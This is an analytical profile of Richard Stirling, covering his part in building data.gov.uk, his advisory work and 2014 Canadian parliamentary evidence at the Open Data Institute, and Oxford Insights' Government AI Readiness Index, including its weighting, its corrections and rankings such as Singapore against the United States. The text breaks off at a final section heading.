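# Richard Stirling: from UK government open data to Oxford Insights

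## Opening government data at the UK Cabinet Office

Richard Stirling is a former UK civil servant. In 2010 he headed Making Public Data Public, the government project behind data.gov.uk, a website for finding the UK government's datasets. He later became International Director of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company that Tim Berners-Lee and Nigel Shadbolt founded in 2012 to get economic and social benefit from open data. He also co-founded and runs Oxford Insights, a consultancy on governments' use of technology. It publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments by how well placed they are to use AI for the public good. *Richard Stirling*, his speaker profile on the website of the Washington think tank ITIF, lists his jobs but not his education.

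Open data is data that anyone may use, reuse and pass on, without charge or restrictive licences. Maltby (2014), who was then running the Cabinet Office's open data work, defined it in nearly those words for fellow civil servants in *Open data*. Publishing data is not enough to meet this definition. Andrew Stott, who directed data.gov.uk, pointed out in *Open Government Data in the UK* (2012) that departments had already "published" much data in formats that nobody could reuse, under restrictive licences, for a fee, or where nobody could find it. Opening such data meant changing its terms and file format as much as uploading anything new.

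### How data.gov.uk came about

In spring 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to lunch at Chequers and asked him how Britain could best use the internet. Berners-Lee told him to put all the government's data on the web, and Brown agreed immediately. Chatfield and Crabtree (2010), in *The inside story of opening up British government data*, add that a month later Berners-Lee came back with Shadbolt, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, and they planned a new government team over tea in the garden of No 10.

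Ministers had already held private seminars on public information in 2007, followed by a review and then a taskforce, but neither politicians nor senior officials treated the work as a priority. The scandal over MPs' expenses changed that. Brown announced Berners-Lee's appointment in June 2009 as part of his response to the scandal, presenting it as a transparency measure.

Stott, who had just become the Cabinet Office's Director of Digital Engagement, wrote the plan for what became data.gov.uk. According to Archives of IT's *Interview with Andrew Stott*, No 10 asked him on his first day for a strategy on government data, and Brown announced the plan within a week. Shadbolt (2010), in *data.gov.uk*, listed the main terms of reference of Making Public Data Public: a single point of access to all public UK datasets, common standards for releasing them, and licences that allowed reuse.

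By Stott's account, the central team had four people. Their website held metadata (descriptions of each dataset and where to find it), while the data stayed with the department that owned it. The team could therefore publish very little without a department's agreement, and most of its work was persuasion. Stott collected the excuses departments gave, including that the data was wrong, that people would point out the errors, that somebody would use it to make league tables, and that IT suppliers would charge a fortune to extract it. He advised compromising in the first phase on which data a department released, but never on the licence. He told his interviewer that working with those who were willing had achieved more than arguing with those who weren't.

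Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, was the hardest case. It earned the government tens of millions of pounds and guarded its rights closely. Web developers kept telling Berners-Lee and Shadbolt that "80 per cent" of useful data depended on its maps. The two men wrote to Brown, and Liam Byrne at the Treasury decided to find the £20 million or so that free maps would cost. On 1 April 2010, the government released 37 gigabytes of map data.

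By then the site was public, having launched on 21 January 2010 with over 2,500 datasets. Developers had been able to try a password-protected preview since 30 September 2009. Tennison (2010), in *Why linked data for data.gov.uk*, praised a small team for building the site fast and cheaply on open source software, "unlike a lot of UK government IT". Jeni Tennison had worked on the project, so her praise is not neutral, but outside observers also remarked on the speed and low cost.

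The project survived Labour's loss of power in May 2010. On 29 May the new prime minister, David Cameron, wrote to his Cabinet ministers with a list of transparency commitments, and his government set up a Public Sector Transparency Board to see that departments kept them. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, chaired the board, and its members included Berners-Lee, Shadbolt, Tom Steinberg of the civic technology group mySociety and the economist Rufus Pollock. The board first met on 24 June, and *New Public Sector Transparency Board and Public Data Transparency Principles* (2010) gives the eleven draft principles it discussed. Several repeat, almost word for word, principles that Shadbolt had presented in March under Labour: machine-readable files, one access point, open standards and a licence that permits commercial reuse. The March list called for any raw dataset to appear as linked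 data, a format in which each item has its own web address so that programs can connect it with other data, but under the June draft, departments were to release the file as it was and convert it later.

The new government added data about spending. The Treasury released two years of records from COINS, its central spending database, which ran to millions of lines. *Open Data*, the government's blog on the subject, reported that Cameron had also committed councils to publishing new items of spending over £500. *Work on Local Spending Data* (2010) acknowledged that the first councils to publish still had technical and licensing problems to solve. Shadbolt told the magazine Information Age, in *Opening the linked web*, that the continuity of thinking between the two governments had been "remarkable".

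### The bicycle accident file

Berners-Lee needed an example to convince the cabinet, and he had one that predated data.gov.uk. Nick Pearce, the head of Brown's policy unit, had previously run a think tank, and one of its interns had died cycling to work. In March 2009 Pearce wondered whether the government could publish its raw data on bicycle accidents. The transport minister's office confirmed by phone that the data existed and that the minister had no objection.

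Chatfield (2010), in *Tim Berners-Lee*, quotes Berners-Lee's account of how a government data file became a public map in 48 hours. Around 10 March, somebody posted a Microsoft Excel file on a government blog, listing the grid references and years of bicycle accidents over three years. The same day, a reader objected to the proprietary format and supplied a version in CSV, a plain-text format with values separated by commas that almost any program can open. Another reader converted that to KML, a format for mapping software. By the next day, a developer had put the accidents on a map, where cyclists could zoom in on their own journey to work and perhaps choose another route. Berners-Lee contrasted this with the usual way a department gets a website, which is to write the requirements, put them out to tender, take the lowest bidder and hold a review.

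This was a favourable case because every row had a location, the use was obvious, and people who knew how to make maps were already reading the blog. Paul Clarke, who had pressed the button to publish the file, was more cautious than Berners-Lee about drawing conclusions from it. In a post on the day data.gov.uk launched, he asked whether "real people and real businesses" would use the results, and whether departments would keep their files up to date for anyone who built products on them.

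### What users complained about

On 27 November 2009, while data.gov.uk was still in preview, Stirling sent the developers testing it an update that described some of its faults. Gray (2009) forwarded the message to a wider mailing list in *Update on data.gov.uk*. Search was weak because the site had so little metadata, and Stirling admitted that this made finding data "a bit of a pain". The team had dropped a planned wiki, where users could have shared notes on each dataset, and its designers were still working on it. He expected richer metadata to improve search, and he wanted data.gov.uk to become a full part of CKAN, the Open Knowledge Foundation's catalogue system, so that outside programs could query the listings directly.

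Two months later the same faults were visible to the public. When Clarke searched for "crime", the first result was a dataset on firearms offences in Scotland. Two days after the launch, Sutton (2010) reported broken links to wiki pages in *Couple of problems with data.gov.uk*, and could not find the web address for querying the linked data. Tennison replied that very little of the data was available as linked data yet. In February, Morris (2010) described in *data.gov.uk format verifier* a tool he had built at a hack day to check the datasets' formats, after he and a group of journalists had complained about how many were PDFs and Excel files.

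Advisers on public sector information, commenting on the board's draft principles, said that the government had no strategy for choosing which datasets to seek first and was relying on whatever was readily available. This was a result of working with those who were willing to release data. By January 2011 one user was calling the datasets "pathetic", and Jinfo's *The UK Public Data Project One Year On* (2011) compared the site unfavourably with the London Datastore, whose live Underground data had already led to a network of applications.

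The number of datasets grew to 7,865 by December 2011, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee judged that the government had met 23 of its 25 commitments for the year. The Register's *Thanks for all this data, UK.gov* (2012) reported that the MPs still objected to the dumping of raw data that ordinary people could not follow. Full Fact's *Help public understand government data, urge MPs* quotes the committee singling out local government spending as very difficult to interpret.

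Stirling had raised the same worry two years earlier in a podcast with Paul Miller of Cloud of Data, though the press made his remarks sound stronger. In *Open data hard to understand, says data.gov.uk chief*, Done reports him as conceding that users were struggling and might be reaching conclusions that "weren't quite valid". Corrick (2010), in *Data.gov.uk chief admits transparency concerns*, circulated a more guarded version from the trade publisher Kable, in which Stirling said he would worry about people making such assumptions if he were at the Office for National Statistics. In both reports, he thought users had trouble understanding the data. To help them, the site already carried short summaries that gave the data some context, and he thought the team would probably add charts for the datasets that attracted most interest.

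### What Stirling did, and who else has a claim

The strongest evidence for Stirling's role was published at the time. He signed the November 2009 update from "Digital Engagement", the part of the Cabinet Office that Stott directed. In it he described weeks spent helping data owners inside government pick out datasets for release. *Podcast on setting up data.gov.uk* (2010), posted on the government's blog on 18 March, introduced him as Head of data.gov.uk. In the 37-minute podcast, he and Richard Wallis of the software company Talis discussed why the project began, its very short development period, and the plan to publish linked data alongside ordinary files. By 29 July, when the blog posted *Richard Stirling talks about progress on data.gov.uk* (2010), his title was head of Making Public Data Public and lead on data.gov.uk. Kable described him that week as leading the team that ran the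 site. The blog belonged to his employer, so it is better evidence of his job titles than of who made the decisions.

Clarke's launch-day post is useful evidence because he had no project of his own to promote and was declining credit for the bicycle file. He credited "unsung heroes like Richard Stirling", who had done the "heavy lifting" with departments to get such data. If Clarke meant that file in particular, Stirling was doing this work by March 2009, three months before Brown announced the project. This is consistent with Pearce's part in the story, since an official still has to extract the data when No 10 requests it. Clarke also thanked Tennison and John Sheridan for the linked data work and Paul Jenkins for helping to bring the project together, and said Stott had directed all of it.

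Stirling later described a larger role for himself. Giving evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2014, he called himself "instrumental" in the UK's rollout of open data and said that he had worked in the Cabinet Office to write the initial policy and had done the first 12 months of releases, according to the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2014). His claim about the releases is easy to believe, since dated sources put him on the project from at least November 2009 to July 2010, and Clarke's post may extend that back to the previous March. His claim about the policy is harder to check because his opening remarks did not identify the document. He may have meant the June 2009 plan, which Stott has told an interviewer he wrote himself, or the public data principles. Stirling may well have helped to draft the principles, as officials in such jobs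 usually do, but Shadbolt presented them as the work of the whole project.

ITIF's profile goes further still, crediting Stirling with leading "the design and implementation of the UK's open data policy". Information Age used almost the same words about Berners-Lee and Shadbolt, who it said oversaw the "design and implementation" of data.gov.uk. The University of Southampton, Shadbolt's employer, also gives the two professors a key role, but adds that they worked with a small group of experts under Cabinet Office leadership. Each account favours someone. Speakers' profiles generally come from the speaker, universities promote their professors, and Stott was recalling his own success nearly ten years later.

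Berners-Lee, who had less reason to flatter Stott, said in January 2010 that the Chequers lunch had led to a Cabinet Office team "under Andrew Stott". Chatfield and Crabtree's history names neither Stirling nor Stott and mentions only "a civil service team", so Stirling's absence from it is weak evidence about his role.

Together, the sources support a fairly clear division of labour. Berners-Lee and Shadbolt won over the ministers, Stott wrote the plan and was accountable for it, and Stirling ran the small team that got data out of departments and dealt with the people who used it. It is fair to say that Stirling "led the implementation", at least below Stott's level, but no one else who was there has said that he "led the design" of national policy.

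### Other posts and the What Works Network

According to ITIF's profile, Stirling also worked in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Implementation Unit and the Treasury, and directly for Maude on efficiency and reform. The profile gives no dates for these roles. Maude became Cabinet Office minister with the change of government in May 2010, so Stirling's work for him must have come after that. The order of the other posts is unclear.

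According to the same profile, Stirling led the creation of the What Works Network, a group of research centres that tell public bodies which policies are supported by good evidence. It was modelled on NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. A What Works centre reviews the studies on, say, ways of teaching reading, estimates what each method costs, rates the strength of the evidence on an agreed scale, and publishes the results in a form a head teacher or council officer can act on. It also looks for gaps in the research and advises people running trials, as *New world leading evidence centres to drive better decisions* explains. The network later grew to ten centres, covering subjects from health to local economic growth, according to What Works' *About this blog*.

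Sources credit several people and organisations with helping to start the What Works network. In *Embracing What Works* (2014), the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior official advising the prime minister and cabinet, traced the idea to an ambition he had voiced on his appointment in January 2012. The charity Nesta, which hosted the launch in March 2013, names the Economic and Social Research Council, the Cabinet Office and the Big Lottery Fund as the leaders. David Halpern became the network's National Adviser while continuing to run the Cabinet Office's Behavioural Insights Team, according to *David Halpern appointed as What Works National Adviser*.

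Stirling's involvement is plausible because his list of employers includes the Cabinet Office's Implementation Unit, whose executive director, Will Cavendish, explained the network to the press on launch day (Brecknell, 2013, *New evidence centres will help to “upgrade” civil service policy making*). Stirling could easily have done much of the work of setting up the network from there, but the profile is the only source for the claim that he led it.

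## Advising governments at the Open Data Institute

Stirling left government for the ODI, which officially opened in December 2012. The Technology Strategy Board, a government agency, promised it £10 million over five years, and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network added $750,000, according to The Economist's *Beggar thy neighbour*. The institute ran training courses, advised governments and gave young companies desks and business advice at its London office. By April 2014 it had ten start-ups there. Stirling said their combined staff had grown from about 20 when they joined to 50.

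Stirling designed the ODI's corporate membership programme, according to ITIF's profile. McNulty (2014) reported in *Open Data Institute Director Calls for More Open Data* that the programme had 80 members by that July, some paying £50,000 a year. Members also told the ODI how businesses saw open data, and Stirling thought they sounded much like civil servants had about five years earlier.

He then led the advisory practice for four years. ITIF names the UK, Malaysia, Singapore, Tanzania and Shanghai as clients, but doesn't describe the projects. Stirling said in 2014 that the ODI's work with emerging economies focused on Africa, where it was helping governments write open data strategies and support local businesses.

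Stirling was International Director of the ODI by 10 April 2014. The ODI was then about 18 months old, so four years of advisory work there can't have ended before late 2016. His starting date is less clear, but if he helped set up the What Works Network, which launched in March 2013, he may have joined the ODI a few months after it opened.

### Four hundred versions of one table

In April 2014, Stirling gave evidence by video link to the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, which was studying how the federal government published its data. The transcript is his fullest early public statement on open data.

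Mathieu Ravignat, an MP, asked Stirling how a large government could get all its departments to publish to a common standard. Stirling said he had learned from experience not to dictate to departments, or to issue a standard once and expect everyone to follow it. His example was council spending. In theory, 454 local authorities in the UK published the same table every month, but in practice there were "around 400 elegant variations on the theme". Council staff knew what they were supposed to produce, he said, but they were following a process they didn't understand, and "they can't see what good looks like". They ended up with a file that looked like a CSV and were happy with it.

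The Local Public Data Panel's *Local Spending Data Guidance* (2010) set out 15 columns in a fixed order, nine of them compulsory. Each file had to have exactly one header line, with no blank lines or totals. Councils had to write dates in the form 01/09/2010 and a payment of £25,123 as 25123.00, without a pound sign or comma.

DataHub's *Greater London Authority Spending* describes how inconsistent one public body's spending files were. By summer 2013 the authority had published about 65 files in about 25 different layouts. It wrote dates as "16 Mar 2011" in one file and "21.01.2010" in another, and put some negative amounts in brackets. One supposed CSV was a web page with an "access denied" message, probably because somebody downloaded each file by hand from an internal system.

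Stirling was therefore right about the mess, although he gave no source for the figure of 400. His explanation is less complete. The panel had given councils an example of a good file, but they had no easy way to test their own files against it. Councils could also follow the guidance and still publish figures that were hard to compare, because six columns were optional, a council with no payment date could use the invoice date, and one whose accounts system couldn't separate recoverable VAT could include it.

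### Checking a file against a schema

Stirling told the committee that the ODI had built a "simple validation service" for the "poor desk officer" in a local authority. This was CSVLint, a free online tool that *Introducing CSVLint* (Dodds, 2014) announced five days after the hearing. It checks a file against a schema, a list of rules for which columns a table must have, which cells can't be empty and what form each value must take.

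Suppose a schema requires a date in the form DD/MM/YYYY, a transaction number that never repeats, an amount in plain digits with two decimal places, and a supplier's name. A made-up council then uploads this file:

```
Date,Transaction number,Amount,Supplier name
03/03/2014,1001,25123.00,Smith Paving
4 Mar 2014,1002,"£1,250.00",Jones Catering
05/03/2014,1002,980.50,
```

The first payment passes. The second has a date in the wrong format and an amount with a pound sign and a comma. The third repeats a transaction number and has no supplier. CSVLint would report all four errors so that the officer could correct them and try again. If the officer had left out the quotation marks around £1,250.00, the comma would have split the amount in two, leaving that line with five values under four headings. CSVLint classes this as a fault in the file's structure, separate from the schema's rules.

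Most of these errors are easy to miss in a spreadsheet, where a person can read either style of date, but they matter when a program has to add up payments from hundreds of councils. CSVLint kept no log of uploaded files, so an officer could fix mistakes before publishing. It could not check whether the contents were true, so if the last payment had really been £9,805.00, the wrong amount would still have passed.

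The Open Data Institute's *The status of CSVs on data.gov.uk* (2014) tested more than 20,000 links to CSV files and found that only about a third led to machine-readable data. CSVLint was meant to catch such problems, but it was still an early test version when Stirling recommended the approach to Canada. Dodds acknowledged that the ODI needed people to start using it to prove that it helped.

### Certificates for reliable supply

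Stirling compared open data to a raw material, whose buyers care about certainty of supply, how often they will get a delivery and whether the supplier will talk to them. A clean file is of limited use to a business if the council stops publishing the data next month. The ODI had tried to turn these concerns into a test, called the open data certificate.

To earn an Open Data Certificate, publishers answer a questionnaire. Tennison (2013) explained in *Open Data Certificates Beta* that the questions take the viewpoint of somebody deciding whether to spend time and money building on the data. The Open Data Institute's *Badge levels* defines four grades. The Raw grade requires the data to be accessible and have an open licence. Pilot adds documentation and a dedicated support channel, and Standard adds guaranteed regular updates. Expert also requires a machine-readable record of where the data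 came from and a team to support users. At the launch, Tennison knew of no service that would have earned an Expert certificate.

In *My certificate in open data* (2014), a Cabinet Office official described trying the system. The official entered a list of the government's 300 or so most important datasets, received a Raw certificate, made one small change and moved up to Pilot. The head of data.gov.uk was less excited and pointed out that many datasets had basic errors that needed correcting long before anyone assessed them for a certificate.

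The ODI still runs the service and, in *About ODI Certificates*, promotes the badge as an "independent mark of quality". That description seems generous for single datasets, since the grade depends on the publisher's own answers to the questionnaire.

### The £200 million saving

Stirling told the committee that the ODI had worked with others to identify £200 million of cash savings in the National Health Service. Mastodon C, one of the ODI's start-ups, did the work with Open Health Care UK, another young company, and the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre. The ODI gave the team money and business advice.

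They studied statins, which lower cholesterol. Under NHS guidelines, doctors were supposed to start most patients on a cheap unbranded statin, since a patented one could cost 20 times as much. The team searched 37 million rows of prescription data for areas where doctors chose the expensive drugs. Branded products made up 35% of statin prescriptions in Shropshire but 8% in Hardwick, near Derby, a gap that is hard to explain by differences between patients. The team estimated that the NHS would have spent over £200 million less if every doctor had prescribed the cheap drugs.

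The £200 million was an estimate of what the NHS could have saved in the past. The Economist noted that the prices the NHS actually paid were not open data, which made the estimate less precise. More importantly, atorvastatin, which accounted for about two-thirds of spending on statins, had since lost patent protection and fallen in price by 90%, so most of the saving was no longer available by the time Stirling cited it in Canada, 16 months later. The Open Data Institute's *Prescription savings worth millions identified by ODI incubated company* cautioned that not all the spending was "waste", because the right prescription varies from patient to patient.

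The underlying point has held up better than the figure. A later academic study, *Price versus clinical guidelines in primary care statin prescribing*, estimated that the NHS could have saved £2.8 billion of the £6.3 billion it spent on statins between 2004 and 2018. The estimate comes from a simulation in which every practice prescribes only the most cost-effective drug, so it is best read as an upper limit.

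### Peer-to-peer lending and McKinsey's $3 trillion

Stirling's second example was peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend to each other or to businesses through a website instead of a bank. He said the ODI had worked with the Bank of England to "prove" that a regulator could take a "data-rich but regulation-light" approach to a market.

The Open Data Institute (2013) obtained records from the three biggest British platforms, covering £378 million of lending between October 2010 and May 2013. It split the loans into about 14 million parts, each one lender's share of one loan and typically worth £10, and mapped where the money came from and where it went. Southern regions lent more, while borrowers were spread fairly evenly. The study showed that platforms could publish very detailed records, which a regulator might well find useful. It did not show that light regulation worked, because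 it didn't compare outcomes such as losses or fraud under different rules.

The Bank of England did publish a working paper on the subject, *Peer-to-peer lending and financial innovation in the United Kingdom* (Atz and Bholat, 2016). It analysed nearly 14 million loan agreements and drew on interviews with the platforms' founders, but it was again about the history and geography of lending. Stirling's estimate of the market's size, $1 billion a year, was if anything too low. The platforms lent £900 million in the first nine months of 2014, according to the Open Data Institute's *The Power Of Exponential Growth* (2014).

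The largest number he used came from the consultancy McKinsey, which he said had valued "this market" at $3 trillion. The committee's June 2014 report, *Open Data*, gives McKinsey's range as $3.2 trillion to $5.4 trillion a year worldwide, across seven sectors including education, transport and health care. This was an estimate of the value that open data from companies and governments could help to unlock, not the size of a market. Over half was consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay, which doesn't count towards GDP. When an MP pressed him, Stirling correctly described the figure as the sum of efficiency gains across the world.

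He had also offered the ODI's projects as examples of how the $3 trillion "stands up", but they are too small to support that figure. Even if the NHS had saved the full £200 million, that would have been about 0.01% of McKinsey's total. David Eaves, an open data consultant who appeared before the same committee, advised it to be "very, very cautious" about such figures.

### Jo Bates's objection

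Jo Bates, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield who studied the politics of open data, spoke at the same hearing. She told the MPs that there was "no simple linear trajectory" from opening data to benefiting society, and that some uses might even do harm. Financial firms use open weather data to sell weather derivatives, contracts that pay out when bad weather costs a business money. Bates argued that a business with this protection has less reason to demand action on climate change. She offered no evidence that companies had behaved this way, but the incentive is plausible. Sales of the contracts would count as economic growth even if they had this effect.

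Bates also worried about who would benefit. Most people can't analyse a complex government dataset and need somebody to do it for them, so she wanted governments to pay for partnerships between researchers, local communities and civil society groups.

Diane Ablonczy, another MP, asked Stirling what the benefit was, since open data for its own sake looked like a lot of work for little return. He replied that data was "an enabler of things in the economy" and that the benefits came when people found out how to do things "faster, cheaper, or better". He said governments were only now moving on from releasing data to thinking about products and services, and how to support the businesses that made them.

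This concedes Bates's main point that publication alone isn't enough, but doesn't address her question about who gains. Stirling said the UK chose which datasets to release first by their likely impact, after consulting industry panels and a group of data users. Bates answered that civil society groups had found it hard to get the data they needed through the official request service, and that the UK's approach was "very economically driven".

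The statins project gives each of them some support. Publishing the prescription data could save money only after programmers and doctors had found the pattern and doctors had changed what they prescribed. Goldacre went on to lead the team behind OpenPrescribing, a website that updates its analysis of English prescribing every month and had over 100,000 users in a year, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenPrescribing*. It is the sort of lasting service Stirling had in mind, although a university team built it, and its users include patients and researchers as well as NHS staff.

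### What Canada took from him

Stirling used a country ranking, the Open Data Barometer, to show the MPs where Canada lagged. It scored 77 countries on their readiness for open data, the data they had released and its effects, relying partly on a survey of experts. Canada came eighth, but Stirling said it was weaker on social benefits and had yet to release some core data, such as land use, budgets and company identifiers. He didn't mention that the ODI had supported the ranking, though Bates did. She considered it the best comparison available and used it to make her own case, citing Canada's scores of 3 out of 10 for economic impact, 2 for social inclusion and 0 for the environment. Stirling later published his own ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index.

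The committee opened two chapters of its report with quotations from him, one on the presumption that governments should publish their data and the other on data as an enabler. It also repeated his phrase "raw material for the digital age" in its conclusion.

His influence on the 22 recommendations is harder to establish, but two of them resemble practices he had described. He had told the MPs about the UK Anonymisation Network, whose statisticians check that large datasets don't expose individuals, and the committee recommended that Canada consider hiring an independent body to do such checks. He had explained that British departments reported their progress to the Cabinet Office, which published the results, and the committee recommended that Canadian departments publish annual progress reports.

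The committee's report left out Stirling's most practical evidence, including the 400 variations, the validation service and the certificates. The committee recommended more consultation between levels of government to harmonise file formats, but it proposed no way for staff to check that their files complied, which was close to the mistake Stirling had warned about.

### The Open Data Charter and Open North

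Canada had undertaken the study after signing the G8 Open Data Charter of 2013. Stirling told the MPs that this agreement had created a political opportunity, because the signatories would release data that people could combine across borders. ITIF lists him as a lead steward of the international Open Data Charter, a separate set of principles for publishing government data that isn't limited to the G8. He was also a board member of Open North, a Canadian open data non-profit. ITIF gives no dates for either post and doesn't describe what he did in them, so they indicate his standing among open data specialists more than any particular achievement.

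## Founding Oxford Insights and building its index

Stirling co-founded Oxford Insights, according to ITIF, which doesn't say who founded it with him. The firm existed by 2017, when it published its first ranking of governments' readiness for AI. Some accounts put the founding around 2015, but Stirling was at the ODI until at least late 2016, so he would have started the firm while still working there. Late 2016 or 2017 fits the rest of his career better.

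He was chief executive by about 2019, according to ITIF, and still held the post in early 2025, when he gave an interview to a newspaper in Kazakhstan.

### What the firm sells

The firm's website, *We make technology work for the public good*, divides its services into strategy, delivery (building digital services) and evaluation. Most of the clients it names are public bodies. For the Department of Health and Social Care, the firm designed a reporting platform on preventing harm from gambling, and for the Ministry of Justice it worked on matching people with bail accommodation to relieve pressure on prisons. For Ofgem, the energy regulator, it compared how UK regulators were adopting AI. It also looked for places in Bulgaria where shared "data spaces" could work, and helped Kenya's government and the United Nations Development Programme build AI skills among officials.

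Much of this is ordinary digital consultancy, closer to Stirling's work at the Cabinet Office than to research on AI. The trade body ADS describes the firm similarly in its member profile, *Oxford Insights*, but adds user research. The firm seems to be small. Its latest index credits 17 people as authors or researchers, some of whom may not be permanent staff.

### From 11 measures to 69

Stirling's company, Oxford Insights, first ranked governments' readiness for AI in 2017, covering the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* extended the ranking to 194 countries and territories, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries.

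The 2019 edition used 11 measures. Singapore came first with 9.186, the UK second with 9.069, and Germany third, 0.006 ahead of the United States, according to DataIQ's *The UK is AI ready according to index*. By 2021 the firm was using 42 indicators, and the United States ranked first. MeriTalk's *Report U.S. Ranks First in Government AI Readiness Index* attributed this largely to the size and maturity of the American technology sector.

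The US government may have improved in those two years, but the firm had also changed what it counted. Comparing a country's rank across editions is therefore risky, although governments and newspapers do it every year.

### How indicators become a score

The 2024 edition ranked 188 countries by how ready their governments were to use AI in public services. It grouped 40 indicators into ten dimensions, and those into three pillars: government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure. According to *Data Critique*, part of a UCLA project that analysed the results, the firm did some desk research of its own, mainly on government policy and data, but took most of the numbers from other organisations. Its sources included United Nations surveys of online government, activity on the software site GitHub, university rankings and a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

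The arithmetic was simple. The firm averaged the indicators in each dimension, then the dimensions in each pillar, then the three pillars. A made-up country might score as follows:

| Pillar | Dimension scores | Pillar score |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 100, 60, 70, 50 | 70 |
| Technology sector | 30, 40, 50 | 40 |
| Data and infrastructure | 80, 70, 90 | 80 |

Its total is (70 + 40 + 80) / 3, or 63.3.

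Suppose the 100 is for "vision", a dimension that relied on two international catalogues of AI policies. If the country had scored zero there, its government pillar would fall to 45 and its total would drop 8.3 points to 55. To regain those points through its technology sector, it would have to raise that pillar from 40 to 65. Publishing a strategy is much easier than building an industry, so a government that wanted to climb the table quickly would publish a strategy first.

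Indicators also count for different amounts, even though weights are equal at each level. In a pillar with four dimensions, an indicator that has a dimension to itself accounts for a twelfth of the total score, while one of five in its dimension accounts for a sixtieth.

Many countries lacked some data, and the firm usually filled each gap with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This can make a poorly documented country look more like its neighbours than it is. The firm couldn't do this for some indicators in 11 countries, including the United States and Canada, because no comparable country had the figure. It left out seven countries because they had data for fewer than half the indicators. Most were small island states, but they also included Monaco and North Korea.

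### What changed in 2025

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote the eighth and newest edition for the firm. Stirling is not listed among its authors or researchers. They broadened the index's question to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They argued that public services were only one route to that benefit, since a government can also promote AI in schools or hospitals, buy it from companies, and protect people from its harms.

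The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars, and ranks 195 countries, including all seven that were missing the year before. The new pillars are:

- **Policy capacity:** a clear national policy on AI, with resources and international cooperation behind it.
- **AI infrastructure:** computing power, technical networks and usable data.
- **Governance:** principles and rules that protect people's rights.
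- **Public sector adoption:** testing AI in government and expanding what works, along with online services.
- **Development and diffusion:** the AI industry, skilled people, and the use of AI by businesses and researchers.
- **Resilience:** preparation for AI's risks to safety, security, jobs and the environment.

These pillars no longer count equally. The published scores fit a weighted average that gives 25% each to AI infrastructure and to development and diffusion, 15% each to governance and to public sector adoption, and 10% each to policy capacity and to resilience. Those weights reproduce the published totals to within about 0.01 points for ten countries, from the United States to Peru.

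The United States came first with 88.36, ahead of France with 80.81 and the UK with 77.75. The Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China ranked fourth to eighth, all less than one point apart. Guinea-Bissau came last.

The weights matter a good deal below first place. If all six pillars counted equally, the United States would still win comfortably, but Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth and China would drop from eighth to 12th.

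On 27 October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its latest. Earlier that month, the firm proposed an index for cities, based on a study of Abu Dhabi, in *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026).

### Why Stirling preferred Singapore

In The Astana Times' *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government*, an interview from early 2025, Stirling named Singapore as the most AI-ready government, although the 2024 edition of his own firm's index had ranked the United States first and Singapore second. He cited Singapore's "good balanced performance". He said it had worked out what it wanted from AI and what limits to set, had invested in its technology sector for 20 or 30 years, and had dealt with the problems of collecting, cleaning and sharing data. He also knew Singapore as a former ODI client.

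The newspaper attributed the American lead to the country's much larger technology market. Because the index averages three pillars, a large lead on one can outweigh smaller deficits on the other two. For example, if Singapore beat the United States by five points on government and three on data but trailed by 17 on technology, the United States would lead by three points overall. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023) reported a similar pattern, with the United States first overall and Singapore leading two of the three pillars.

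Big economies have an advantage in the technology pillar that a city-state can't match, however good its civil service is. In the 2021 edition, most of the business activity the pillar measured took place in the developed world and the largest economies, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The United States and China alone had 52 AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars.

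The 2025 scores show how much this still matters. The last column gives the number of points that each pillar adds to the American lead once weighted:

| Pillar | Weight | United States | Singapore | Points added to US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 85.00 | 0.75 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 91.77 | 74.46 | 4.33 |
| Governance | 15% | 82.50 | 78.30 | 0.63 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 92.87 | 92.50 | 0.06 |
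| Development and diffusion | 25% | 88.16 | 64.15 | 6.00 |
| Resilience | 10% | 78.28 | 76.42 | 0.19 |

The United States leads by about 12 points, more than ten of which come from the infrastructure pillar and the development and diffusion pillar. The two countries are nearly level on the other four pillars, which are closer to what a government itself does, and almost tied on using AI within the public sector.

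But these figures don't support Stirling's preference for Singapore either. The United States scores higher on all six pillars and is also more balanced, with about 15 points between its best and worst pillars, compared with 28 for Singapore. Stirling was speaking about the previous edition, which used a different method, so the new scores don't show that he was wrong at the time. But anyone who shares his view now needs evidence from outside the index.

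Removing the pillars for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, while keeping the relative weights of the other four, gives a rough ranking of governments alone. Denmark comes first, followed by France, Estonia and the Netherlands. The United States is fifth and Singapore 13th.

There is a reasonable case for counting the technology sector. Stirling told the newspaper that a country needs a domestic industry "able to work with AI", and a ministry with capable local suppliers will probably find it easier to start a project. But a ministry in Singapore can also buy from American companies, so the number of AI firms based in a country is a poor guide to what its government can use. The index is more convincing as a ranking of countries' overall position in AI than of their governments.

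### The ranking that had to be replaced

The firm published the 2025 results in December, then replaced them in January 2026. In a footnote to the new version, it acknowledged that the earlier scores and ranks were incorrect but did not explain what had gone wrong.

By then newspapers had reported the wrong figures. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) put the Philippines 49th, China sixth, South Korea eighth and Taiwan 26th. The corrected table puts the Philippines 43rd, China eighth, South Korea fifth and Taiwan 31st. Kazakhstan, reported as 60th in Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking*, moved to 58th.

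The firm didn't correct everything. The January text still gives the Philippines' rise as seven places, which was true of the December ranking. On the corrected figures, the country rose 13 places.

The same countries are near the top in both versions, despite changes of five or six places. Changes of that size matter, though, when a minister cites a seven-place rise as proof of success.

### Objections to the method

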